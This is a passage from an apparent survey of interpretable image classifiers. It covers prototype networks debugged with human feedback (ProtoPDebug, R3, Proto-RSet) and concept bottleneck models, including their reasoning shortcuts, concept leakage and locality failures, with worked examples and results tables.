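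The results depended heavily on the segmentation model. ProtoMask reached 73.0% accuracy on CUB with SAM2, but only 60.1% with SLIT. In the same set-up, ProtoPNet reached 68.6% and PIP-Net 74.4%, though both had the advantage of photographs cropped to the bird.

ProtoMask's prototypes were also far less consistent about which body part they matched, scoring about 6% with either segmentation model, while ProtoPNet scored between 47% and 64% depending on the cropping. (ProtoPNet's scores are much higher than those in Huang and colleagues' study, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.) Meinert and colleagues attribute the low consistency to the masks. Within a species, masks for the same part recurred on average only 9% of the time with SAM2 and 7% with SLIT. If the segmentation model outlines the head in one photograph and the whole bird in the next, a prototype can't consistently match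 the head. Many of ProtoMask's prototypes instead represented regions that covered much of the bird.

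## ProtoPDebug: training prototypes on human verdicts about them

A radiologist's mask on one mammogram doesn't show where the evidence lies in the next, so IAIA-BL needed at least a box on every training image. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) proposed asking people about the prototypes instead.

In the paper's example, every training photograph of the crested auklet, a seabird, has a blue square on it. A ProtoPNet trained on these photographs learns a prototype for the square, so it fails to recognise auklets without a square and misclassifies other birds with a square as auklets. An annotator working with masks would have to separate the bird from the square in each photograph. But the square is irrelevant wherever it appears, so a single verdict on its prototype covers every image in which that prototype activates.

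Deleting the bad prototype doesn't work well. If training continues, another prototype can learn the square. If the other prototypes stay frozen and only the last layer is trained, the network has to rely on prototypes that never learned much of use, because the square alone was enough to fit the training data. When Bontempelli and colleagues trained a network on photographs with such squares, both prototypes of one species matched the square. With an extra loss term that forced the two apart, one still matched the square and the other matched nothing useful.

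### The debugging loop

ProtoPDebug starts from a trained ProtoPNet. For each prototype, it retrieves the training images on which the prototype activates most, five in the bird experiments and ten for X-rays, and highlights the matching regions. A person marks a region as a confound if it shows something irrelevant, or as valid if it shows particularly good evidence. The method cuts out the marked region, passes it through the backbone and stores the resulting vector in a forbidden or a valid set. The person can forbid a region for all classes or only one, since snow may be good evidence for "winter" and bad evidence for "wolf". The method then fine-tunes the network and repeats the loop until the person finds no more confounds.

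Fine-tuning adds two terms to ProtoPNet's loss. Let $P_y$ be the prototypes of class $y$, $F_y$ its forbidden vectors, $V_y$ its valid vectors and $C$ the number of classes. The forgetting and remembering losses are

$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_y \max_{p \in P_y,\, f \in F_y} s(p, f) \qquad \ell_{\text{rem}} = -\frac{1}{C} \sum_y \min_{p \in P_y,\, v \in V_y} s(p, v)$$

where $s$ is ProtoPNet's usual similarity. Suppose the auklet has two prototypes, at squared distances 0.1 and 4 from the forbidden vector of the blue square. Their similarities to it are about 2.40 and 0.22. The forgetting loss takes the larger value, so training pushes the first prototype away from the square. Because the square stays in the forbidden set, the loss also penalises any prototype that moves towards it later.

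The remembering loss pulls together the least similar pair of prototype and valid vector. This is slightly odd, because a prototype is easier to understand if it matches only one part. If a person approves both a head and a wing, the loss is lowest when every prototype resembles both. Bontempelli and colleagues used this loss only in the later rounds of the X-ray experiment, with a small weight.

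A verdict on one patch applies to patches in other images only to the extent that the network gives them similar vectors. The forgetting loss keeps prototypes away from vectors close to the forbidden one, which works if all blue squares have similar vectors. Sky is more varied, so forbidding a patch of clear sky may not prevent a prototype of cloudy sky.

### Coloured squares: three corrections against thousands of masks

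Barnett and colleagues had suggested testing IAIA-BL on a known confound, and Bontempelli and colleagues did so. They took the first five species in CUB and added coloured squares to the training images of three of them, with one colour per species and a random position in each image. The 132 test images had no squares.

The feedback was simulated. ProtoPDebug received three cut-outs, one of each square, at the start of training. Depending on the version, IAIA-BL received either three masks or masks for 5%, 20% or 100% of the training images. Rotation and other distortions had expanded the original 150 photographs to 4,500.

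All the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, but plain ProtoPNet did much worse on the test images than a ProtoPNet trained on images without squares. IAIA-BL with three masks was no better than plain ProtoPNet. More masks helped, but even with all of them IAIA-BL didn't match the network trained without squares. ProtoPDebug matched it with three corrections, although it sometimes picked up another confound, water, that nobody had forbidden.

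This is better evidence than a higher agreement score, because the test removed the confound and measured the predictions. But the comparison favours ProtoPDebug, because a square of fixed size and colour is about the easiest confound to describe with one example. Bontempelli and colleagues did give IAIA-BL an advantage by using the test images to choose its loss weight, but they tried only four values and found the results inconsistent. They didn't report IAIA-BL's results on natural backgrounds or X-rays, so the claim that verdicts work better than masks depends on this one artificial dataset.

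### Natural backgrounds: verdicts from crowd workers

For the next experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues looked for bird species whose usual background misleads the network. They pasted test birds onto the backgrounds of other species and compared a network trained on whole photographs with one trained on birds alone. They built the dataset from the 20 species with the largest gap between the two networks and gave feedback on the five worst.

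This feedback came from laypeople recruited through the website Prolific, with ten new participants in each round. They saw the highlighted patches and said whether each covered part of the bird or only background. A patch counted as a confound if at least 80% of them chose background. Participants took six seconds per image on average and agreed with each other 96% of the time.

In the first round, 19 of 97 patches were background, including branches and sky. After fine-tuning, the prototypes mostly stopped matching these, but one species' prototype now matched the sea. Six patches were background in the second round and three in the third. The procedure then stopped, because it accepts a prototype if its single strongest match is on the bird. The three rounds contained 249 patches, which one person could judge in about 25 minutes.

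The table compares plain ProtoPNet with the debugged network. F1 combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1. Activation precision, the measure from IAIA-BL, is used here for the share of a prototype's strongest activation that falls on the bird. Each species has two prototypes, so the table gives two values for each species.

| Species | F1, ProtoPNet | F1, ProtoPDebug | Activation precision, ProtoPNet | Activation precision, ProtoPDebug |
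|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.73, 0.48 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.27, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

The gains are large for two species and small for the others. An earlier version of the paper (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022), written before the experiment with crowd workers, reported an average F1 of only 0.62 after debugging, so the gains may also vary between runs. The two prototypes of each species also end up with almost the same activation precision, so they may well be duplicates. The loss does not prevent this, and the participants had no reason to object to seeing the same part of the bird twice.

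### COVID X-rays: verdicts from the researchers

The last experiment used chest X-rays labelled as showing COVID-19 or no disease. DeGrave and colleagues had already found that classifiers trained on these images rely heavily on confounds, such as text printed on the scans. The training set had 250 positive and 7,390 negative images, and the test set came from other collections. Bontempelli and colleagues judged the prototypes in their own lab, without a radiologist, and forbade only obvious confounds, such as arms, elbows and areas outside the body.

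F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54. Without the remembering loss, F1 after the last round was only 0.40. If these scores are averages over the two classes, as in the experiment with squares, 0.54 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.49 expected from random guessing with equal odds, and 0.26 is about what a classifier would score by labeling every test image positive. Debugging seems to have stopped the network from labeling nearly every image as COVID, but the network was still not a useful diagnostic tool.

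### What a verdict leaves open

People can only reject a confound they can see. Bontempelli and colleagues acknowledge that debugging is hard when people can't understand the prototypes, and say that projection already addresses this by tying each prototype to a training patch. But they turned projection off in their experiments because on confounded data it moved prototypes towards the confounds. Even with projection, some confounds are invisible, like the JPEG artefacts in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment.

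A verdict also doesn't specify what the prototype should represent. A prototype that satisfies "not the sky" could represent the beak, the belly, or a mixture of the two. The crowd workers only had to distinguish the bird from the background, which could have been done without them by using a mask around the bird. Their approval therefore shows that the prototypes were on the bird, but not that each one had a consistent meaning.

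### Learning from ratings

In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 5, which give more detail than a choice between keeping and dropping a prototype. They used six crowd workers for each of 700 pairs of a prototype and a CUB photograph. The raters first scored how well the highlighted area overlapped with the bird, and could then add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the highlighted part was.

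The researchers used 500 of the rated pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how much people would like a prototype's activation on a given image. It learns from comparisons. If two highlighted images have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the model's probability that people prefer the first is

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Comparing the 500 pairs with one another produced 49,000 training examples. The reward model matched the human ranking in 90% of comparisons among the remaining pairs.

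The method, R3, then changes a trained ProtoPNet in three steps. It moves mediocre prototypes closer to the patches they match in high-reward images. It replaces prototypes whose average reward is very low with random patches from the same class, if the patches score well enough. Finally, it retrains the whole network with ProtoPNet's original loss.

The first two steps sharply reduce accuracy, because the rest of the network no longer fits the prototypes. With a VGG-19 backbone and ten prototypes per class, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 50.4%, and retraining raised it to 79.6%. Five of the six networks ended up between 0.8 and 2.0 percentage points more accurate than before, and the sixth lost 0.3 points. Average activation precision rose from 73% to 87%, and the improvement lasted through retraining, even though the original loss had allowed the bad prototypes.

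Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy and interpretability don't conflict in the long run. But their main comparison is with the original ProtoPNet, so some of the accuracy gain could come from the additional training. The test photographs also have the same typical backgrounds as the training photographs, unlike in the experiment with coloured squares. Each rating covers one image, so a prototype that matches the head in one photograph and the wing in the next can still get a high reward. Some duplicates also remained.

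### Choosing among equally good networks

Both methods described so far have to retrain the network after collecting feedback, and retraining may not make the change the person asked for. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid retraining by computing a large set of good networks in advance and letting users choose among them. A Rashomon set is the set of models that perform almost equally well on a task.

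Finding every good ProtoPNet is impossible in practice, so the method, Proto-RSet, fixes the backbone and the prototypes and varies only the weights $w$ of the last layer. Each prototype has one weight, for its own class. Near the best weights $w^*$, a quadratic formula approximates the training loss, and the good networks are those with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top H\, (w - w^*) \le \theta - \ell(w^*)$$

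where $\ell(w^*)$ is the lowest loss, $\theta$ is the highest acceptable loss, and the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. This set is an ellipsoid. Removing prototype $j$ means setting $w_j = 0$, which cuts a flat slice through the ellipsoid. If the slice is empty, no good network can do without that prototype.

Take two prototypes with best weights of 1 each, and let the loss be allowed to rise by 0.2. Suppose they usually activate on the same images, so that

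$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Setting the first weight to 0 and raising the second to 1.9 increases the loss by only 0.095, so Proto-RSet can remove the first prototype. If the prototypes were unrelated, with 0 in place of 0.9, changing the second weight couldn't compensate for losing the first prototype. The loss would rise by 0.5, and Proto-RSet wouldn't remove it.

Donnelly and colleagues tested this on CUB after adding coloured squares to the training images of 100 species. They asked 31 Prolific participants to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. The participants took 33.6 minutes on average and removed about 81 prototypes each. The researchers then had the other methods remove the same prototypes.

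| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Setting the weights to 0 | almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| The same, then refitting the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

ProtoPDebug had the best average but was very unreliable. Refitting the last layer preserved accuracy about as well as Proto-RSet, but it only discourages the network from using the removed prototypes, so the network can start using some of them again. Removing prototypes worked better here than Bontempelli and colleagues' argument against it would suggest, perhaps because half the species had no squares and the network had many more prototypes to use instead.

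Proto-RSet guarantees good performance only on the training data. If a confound predicts the training labels well enough, every network that ignores it may fall outside the set. This could matter in the second case study, in which the researchers, as non-experts, removed nine of the 21 prototypes in a skin-lesion classifier, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet blocked the removal of a tenth that also looked confounded, and forcing the removal lowered accuracy to 57.9%. Donnelly and colleagues present the block as protection against an unreasonable request, but the same drop would be expected if the network depended on a real confound that the test images share. The fixed backbone is another limitation, since the vectors that the remaining prototypes match can still contain information about the confound.

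### Correcting what a prototype means

Recent work goes beyond keeping, dropping or reweighting prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability*, co-written by several members of the ProtoPDebug team, lets users guide the splitting of mixed prototypes and tests this in a user study on birds, cars and pets. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) ties image parts to named concepts, so a person who corrects a prototype knows what it is supposed to represent.

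## Concept bottleneck models: predicting labelled concepts first

People can judge a prototype only after training has produced it. For a concept bottleneck model, someone lists the properties that matter before training and labels them in the training data. The network then has to predict these concepts before it predicts anything else. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this idea, which other researchers had used in 2009 to recognise faces and animals. It had fallen out of favour because networks trained directly on the task soon became more accurate.

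A concept bottleneck model consists of a large network $g$ that turns the input $x$ into $k$ concept scores, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a smaller network $f$ that predicts the label from these scores alone, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. To build one, Koh and colleagues resize a layer of an ordinary network to $k$ units and add a loss that compares each unit with its concept label $c$. Concept bottleneck models require explanation supervision, which is optional in SENN and ProtoPNet.

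### Three training schemes

Let $L_C$ be the error on the concepts and $L_Y$ the error on the label, both summed over the training examples.

| Scheme | What $g$ minimises | What $f$ minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $L_C(g(x), c)$ | $L_Y(f(c), y)$ |
| Sequential | $L_C(g(x), c)$ | $L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$, with $g$ already trained |
| Joint | $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)$ | the same sum |

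In the independent scheme, $f$ learns from the annotators' concept labels but receives $g$'s imperfect scores when the model is in use. Sequential training removes this mismatch, so $f$ can learn to give less weight to concepts that $g$ predicts badly. Joint training also lets $g$'s concept scores change if that improves the label predictions. With $\lambda$ close to 0, the joint model is an ordinary network, and with a very large $\lambda$ it behaves like the sequential one.

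### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the three schemes on two datasets. The first has 36,369 knee X-rays, and the task is to grade osteoarthritis severity from 0 to 3. Radiologists graded each image on ten concepts, such as joint space narrowing and bone spurs, which they also use to assess the disease.

The second dataset is CUB, with 112 of its bird attributes. Each label came from a single crowd worker, and workers disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. The researchers therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same labels. This removes noise but makes the labels a weaker check on the explanation, because a network that recognises the species by any means can fill in all 112 attributes correctly, including the belly colour of a bird seen from behind.

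The table gives the root-mean-square error (roughly the typical size of a mistake) for knees and the share of wrong answers for birds. The ordinary network has no concept scores, so its concept errors come from a linear probe, a simple model trained afterwards to predict the concepts from the network's internal values.

| Model | Knees, grade | Knees, concepts | Birds, species | Birds, concepts |
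|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the knee X-ray task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network using about a quarter as much training data. On the bird task, the independent and sequential models had error rates more than six percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and joint training closed most of that gap.

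Low concept error on birds is easy to achieve because an attribute is absent in about nine cases out of ten. Always answering "absent" would give an error of about 10%, close to the probe's 9.3%. F1 separates the models better, at 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probe.

A probe on a SENN trained on the knee X-rays had a concept error of 0.676, almost the same as a probe on the ordinary network. SENN's unlabelled concepts therefore didn't make the radiologists' concepts any easier to recover. If people already know which concepts they want, training on them directly seems to work much better than trying to recover them later.

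### Correcting a concept by hand

Because $f$ sees only the concept scores, a user can overwrite one and watch the prediction change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model grades a knee with the formula

$$\hat{y} = 0.1 + 0.5\,n + 0.4\,s + 0.2\,h$$

where $n$ is the narrowing of the joint space, $s$ the size of the bone spurs and $h$ the hardening of the bone. (The real $f$ for knees was a network with three layers.) For one X-ray the model predicts $n = 1$, $s = 2$ and $h = 0.5$, which gives a grade of $0.1 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.5$. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact and sets $s$ to 0. The grade falls to 0.7.

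Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their labels. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the predicted grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, the independent model benefited most, because its $f$ had learned from true concept values. Without corrections, it was slightly worse than the others.

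Corrections can also make predictions worse, as they did slightly on the knee data when a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ received the true concepts. The formula above shows how this could happen. Suppose joint training had shrunk the spur score to a quarter of its proper size and raised its weight from 0.4 to 1.6. A spur of size 2 would then have a score of 0.5 and still contribute 0.8, so predictions would not change. But if a radiologist confirmed the spur by entering 2, it would contribute 3.2 and push the grade to 3.9, which is off the scale. Only the concept loss keeps the concept scores on the annotators' scale, and a small $\lambda$ weakens it.

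Correcting bird attributes was more complicated because $f$ takes unbounded scores, not probabilities, in the sequential and joint models. The researchers set each corrected score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values. They also corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and left out parts that weren't visible. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups of corrections. The researchers acknowledge that these results are optimistic, because they assume an expert who makes no mistakes and birds that all look typical of their species. Each correction also describes the species rather than the photograph, so it gives away part of the answer.

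Concept labels helped against one known confound. Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds, a version of CUB with misleading backgrounds that Norrenbrock and colleagues later used to test Q-SENN. The ordinary network classified 37.3% of the test images correctly, and the joint bottleneck model 51.8%. The likely reason is that species with different backgrounds share attributes, so backgrounds predict attributes less well than they predict species. In Norrenbrock and colleagues' comparison, however, a concept bottleneck model did slightly worse than the ordinary network. The protection evidently depends on details of the set-up, so it is not reliable.

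### Why correct answers don't fix the concepts

Concept labels are expensive, but a network trained only on task labels might not learn the right concepts. Suppose the task label is $y = c_1 \text{ XOR } c_2$, which is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. The network might learn the negation of both concepts, because negating both leaves $y$ unchanged.

| True $c_1, c_2$ | Correct label | Learned $\hat{c}_1, \hat{c}_2$ | Predicted label |
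|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every answer is correct and every concept is wrong. More data can't help, because the table already contains every possible case.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. It fits the training labels as well as any model can, but its concepts aren't the intended ones. They studied neuro-symbolic models, in which a network predicts the concepts and a fixed logical rule derives the label. Let $\beta$ be the rule, and let $\alpha$ be a function that says which concepts the network outputs for each combination $c$ of true concepts. The number of functions that get every training label right is

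$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big\{ \beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c) \text{ for every } c \text{ in the training data} \big\}$$

In the XOR example, each of the four combinations can map to either of the two outputs that give the right label. That makes $2^4 = 16$ functions, of which one is intended and 15 are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues use an example with three concepts, which has $4^8 = 65{,}536$ such functions. They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model on this task and collected 30 well-fitting networks of each kind. All 90 networks had learned a shortcut.

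Forcing each predicted concept to depend on only one true concept removed the shortcuts. One way to do this is to use the same network for every concept, so that it inverts either all of them or none. Inverting all three concepts changes the answer to a three-way XOR, so the training labels rule it out. Sharing a network wouldn't help with two concepts, because inverting both leaves the answer unchanged.

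*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rule. If a rule treats two concepts alike, a model can confuse them without getting any label wrong. For example, a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights can classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time. Marconato and colleagues point out that the mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the same concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency.

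### When concept labels settle the meaning

If every concept is labelled in every combination that can occur, only the intended function $\alpha$ remains. Fewer labels can be enough if they are well chosen. In the XOR example, labelling $c_1$ in all four combinations fixes $c_1$, and the rule then determines $c_2$. Labelling both concepts in only two of the combinations also uses four labels, but it leaves $2^2 = 4$ functions, three of which are shortcuts.

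The effect also appears in real driving scenes with 21 concepts. Without concept labels, one of Marconato and colleagues' models had an F1 of 71.4% for the car's actions and 39.4% for the concepts. Training with the labels raised the concept F1 to 60.5% and lowered the action F1 to 68.2%. In many scenes where the car could turn left, annotators had wrongly marked the concepts necessary for the turn as absent, and the model learned to make the same mistake.

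A concept bottleneck model also has to learn the rule, which leaves more room for error. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) counts the shortcuts for a task in which a model sees two handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and predicts whether their sum is odd. There are 64 if the rule is given and about 100,000 if the model has to learn it.

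They then trained a concept bottleneck model on a version of this task with all ten digits. The training data contained no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. The table gives the model's F1 for the label.

| Training | Familiar kinds of pair | Missing kind of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Task labels only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| With all concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| With concept labels, and $f$ also trained on the true digits | 0.97 | 0.97 |

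With concept labels, the model learned to recognise the digits, but the labels didn't determine what $f$ would do with an unfamiliar combination. Training $f$ on the true digits, as the independent scheme does, largely solved this, though the rule it learned still wasn't fully reliable. When Bortolotti and colleagues fed the true digits of the missing pairs directly into $f$, its F1 averaged 0.69 and varied widely between runs.

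These counts treat concepts as discrete values, but real concept scores are continuous and can contain additional information about the label (leakage), which the counts miss. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the known remedies for reasoning shortcuts and still describes finding effective ones that don't need much annotation as an open problem.

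### Concept embedding models

A strict bottleneck also limits accuracy when the labelled concepts leave out something the task needs. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) uses a dataset of celebrity photographs with 256 classes but only six labelled concepts. Six yes-or-no concepts have $2^6 = 64$ combinations, so a model that used only their truth values couldn't tell all the classes apart.

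Adding unlabelled units to the bottleneck gives $f$ the missing information. The drawback is that corrections then have less effect, because the extra units can still carry what the user has just corrected. A concept embedding model instead enlarges the concepts themselves. It computes two vectors from the image for each concept, $\hat{c}_i^{+}$ for the case that the concept is present and $\hat{c}_i^{-}$ for the case that it is absent. From both vectors it computes the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present, and then mixes them:

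$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, \hat{c}_i^{+} + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, \hat{c}_i^{-}$$

The label predictor $f$ receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. As in the joint scheme, training minimises the label error plus a weighted concept error, which is computed from the probabilities.

A user corrects a concept by changing its probability. If the model gives "red bill" a probability of 0.1 and the bird clearly has a red bill, setting the probability to 1 replaces the mixture $0.1\,\hat{c}_i^{+} + 0.9\,\hat{c}_i^{-}$ with $\hat{c}_i^{+}$. To make $f$ respond well to such changes, training randomly replaces some probabilities with the true labels.

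Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that the model is at least competitive in accuracy with ordinary networks and gains more from corrections than standard concept bottleneck models do. However, its explanation is less complete, because the user sees one probability per concept while $f$ receives a whole vector for each. Two photographs with identical probabilities can have different vectors and end up in different classes, and the displayed explanation doesn't show why. On the celebrity photographs, the model can distinguish all 256 classes only by using these differences between vectors. Training on the concept labels fits the probabilities but doesn't limit what else the vectors contain.

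### Labels from other models

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) notes that the human effort needed to label concepts limits how far these models can scale. Many newer designs therefore get their concepts and labels from other models.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these designs. Label-free CBM gives the class names to a language model, GPT-3, and asks it for relevant concepts. A vision-language model such as CLIP can then score how well each concept matches an image. It turns images and phrases into vectors in the same space, so the similarity between a photograph's vector and the vector for "red bill" can be used in place of a label. VLG-CBM builds a dataset with concept labels using Grounding DINO, a network that finds the region of an image matching a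 phrase. This links each label to a place in the image but rules out concepts that have no visible location.

Some language models also have concept layers. For CB-LLM, a language model proposed the concepts and, for text classification, a text-embedding model scored how well each concept fitted a text. Guide Labs, a start-up, built a concept layer into Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, and used other AI models to help annotate the training data. In both cases, other models produced much of what the concept layer was trained to match.

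Machine-made labels can be wrong without anyone noticing, and Bortolotti and colleagues call them potentially unreliable. CLIP's names for Q-SENN's features, for instance, agreed only loosely with the bird attributes. Tapli and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the scores. For each image, they took the 100 highest-scoring concepts and used entropy to measure how evenly the scores were spread. Entropy is highest, at about 4.61, when all 100 concepts score the same. A lower value means that a few concepts stand out, as one would expect if the concepts suit the image.

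One study compared suitable concepts with terms from a Wikipedia article on Roman law by measuring the entropy of a model's concept scores, which is lower when the scores are more concentrated. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, a vision-language model called SAIL had an entropy of 3.66 for the suitable concepts and 4.50 for the legal terms. CLIP, which most of these designs use, had an entropy of 4.48 for both. On CUB, CLIP's scores were slightly more concentrated for the legal terms (4.42) than for the human-annotated bird attributes (4.46). Entropy doesn't measure how many labels are correct, but these similar values are a reason to doubt CLIP's concept labels.

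Their main finding concerns the layer that learns these scores. In Label-free CBM and several similar designs, the concept layer multiplies the image features $z$ by a matrix $W_c$, and the classifier multiplies the result by another matrix $W_f$:

$$\hat{y} = W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c)\, z = W z$$

The two steps amount to a single linear classifier on the image features. With enough different concepts, $W_f$ can undo whatever $W_c$ did, so the choice of concepts hardly matters. Tapli and colleagues confirmed this using random strings such as "yeoxs" as concepts. The model still classified over 85% of the images from the 100 ImageNet classes correctly.

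Their remedy is a non-linear concept layer, which the classifier can't simply undo. This lowered accuracy with suitable concepts from 88.0% to 82.3%. Also training the classifier to imitate an ordinary linear classifier raised accuracy to about 85.5%, still below the ordinary classifier's 91.3%. With random strings as concepts, the non-linear model's accuracy dropped by roughly 25 points, which they take as a sign that its predictions now depend on the concepts. But even with these meaningless concepts, the model was still about 60% accurate on 100 classes, where guessing would score 1%.

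## Testing whether a concept trained on labels means what the label says

Tapli and colleagues' model that used random strings as concepts must have relied on information unrelated to any concept. A network can also do this when people have labelled the concepts and it predicts every label correctly.

The common tern and the Arctic tern both have a red bill. A concept bottleneck model might score "red bill" at 0.6 on every common tern and at 0.9 on every Arctic tern. Both scores round to "present", so the concept prediction is correct in every photograph. But the label predictor $f$ receives the scores, not the rounded values, so it can use a threshold of 0.75 on the "red bill" score to separate the two species, even though both have red bills. Because of this leakage, someone who reads "red bill: present" in the explanation can't tell why the model chose one species over the other.

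Such a gap often lowers the total training loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 for a concept that is present give concept losses of $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$ and $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$, or 0.31 on average. If $f$ can't separate two equally common species, its label loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. In joint training on birds, Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of 0.01, so the gap would add 0.003 to the total loss and could reduce the label loss by up to 0.69. Even with a weight of 1, the gap would add only 0.31. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 would add even less, but $f$ would need larger weights to use the difference.

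Because of this gap, correcting a concept score can also make the prediction worse. When a user confirms that a common tern has a red bill by setting the red-bill score to 1, the output of $f$ shifts toward Arctic tern.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to these soft scores, which are probabilities that the model passes on without rounding. Margeloiu and colleagues first showed leakage in joint training, where the label error directly shapes the scores. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) then showed it in sequential training, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. This is more surprising because the concept network isn't trained on the species labels, but its scores can still differ between species by accident. For instance, the common tern's bill usually has a black tip, which could lower the network's score for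 "red bill", and $f$ can learn to use that difference. In independent training, $f$ learns from the annotators' 0s and 1s, so it can't learn to use such differences.

### One concept at a time

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training models with only one concept each on Koh and colleagues' knee X-rays. The ten concepts in that dataset together determine the osteoarthritis grade fairly well, but a single concept should predict it poorly. For comparison, the researchers measured how well $f$ predicted the grade from that concept's true value, which they call the concept oracle.

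The table gives the root-mean-square error of the predicted grade. The middle columns show the best and worst of the ten one-concept models.

| Model | Best single concept | Worst single concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model predicted the grade almost as well with one concept as with ten, and the choice of concept made little difference. Its single unit must have carried much of the information about the grade, whichever concept it was trained to represent.

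The sequential model had a lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts and the same error on the tenth. The differences are small, and Margeloiu and colleagues consider both the sequential and independent models similar to the oracle, but the sequential model's lower errors fit Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that sequential models leak too. Even the independent model had a slightly lower error than the oracle on six concepts, possibly because its scores are continuous while radiologists' grades are whole numbers, so a score of 1.4 can contain slightly more information than a label of 1.

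On CUB, they compared each concept's contribution to the prediction with what it should have been according to the oracle. The match, measured by $R^2$ (1 would be perfect), was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. They conclude that independent training may be the only scheme that makes concept bottleneck models work as intended.

### Whether a concept depends on the right part of the image

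A concept could also contain no information about the label and still rest on the wrong evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues examined this with three post-hoc heat-map methods, using photographs in which both the joint and the independent model predicted the concept correctly. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the methods highlighted the leg, and the maps for "bill shape" also highlighted areas outside the bill.

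This is weaker evidence than the one-concept test. The paper shows a handful of examples without a score, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing heat maps may not suit concept models. But the result is plausible, and the independent model's failure is interesting because training to predict species can't explain it. The likely cause is that Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, which a network can predict without using the leg.

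*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) studied the question more systematically, using two real datasets and a theoretical analysis. It found that standard concept bottleneck models generally fail to respect locality, though larger datasets with more varied combinations of concepts helped. If every bird with a red bill in the training set also had a forked tail, and vice versa, a network could detect just one of these features and still get both labels right. It could learn to tell them apart only from birds that had one without the other.

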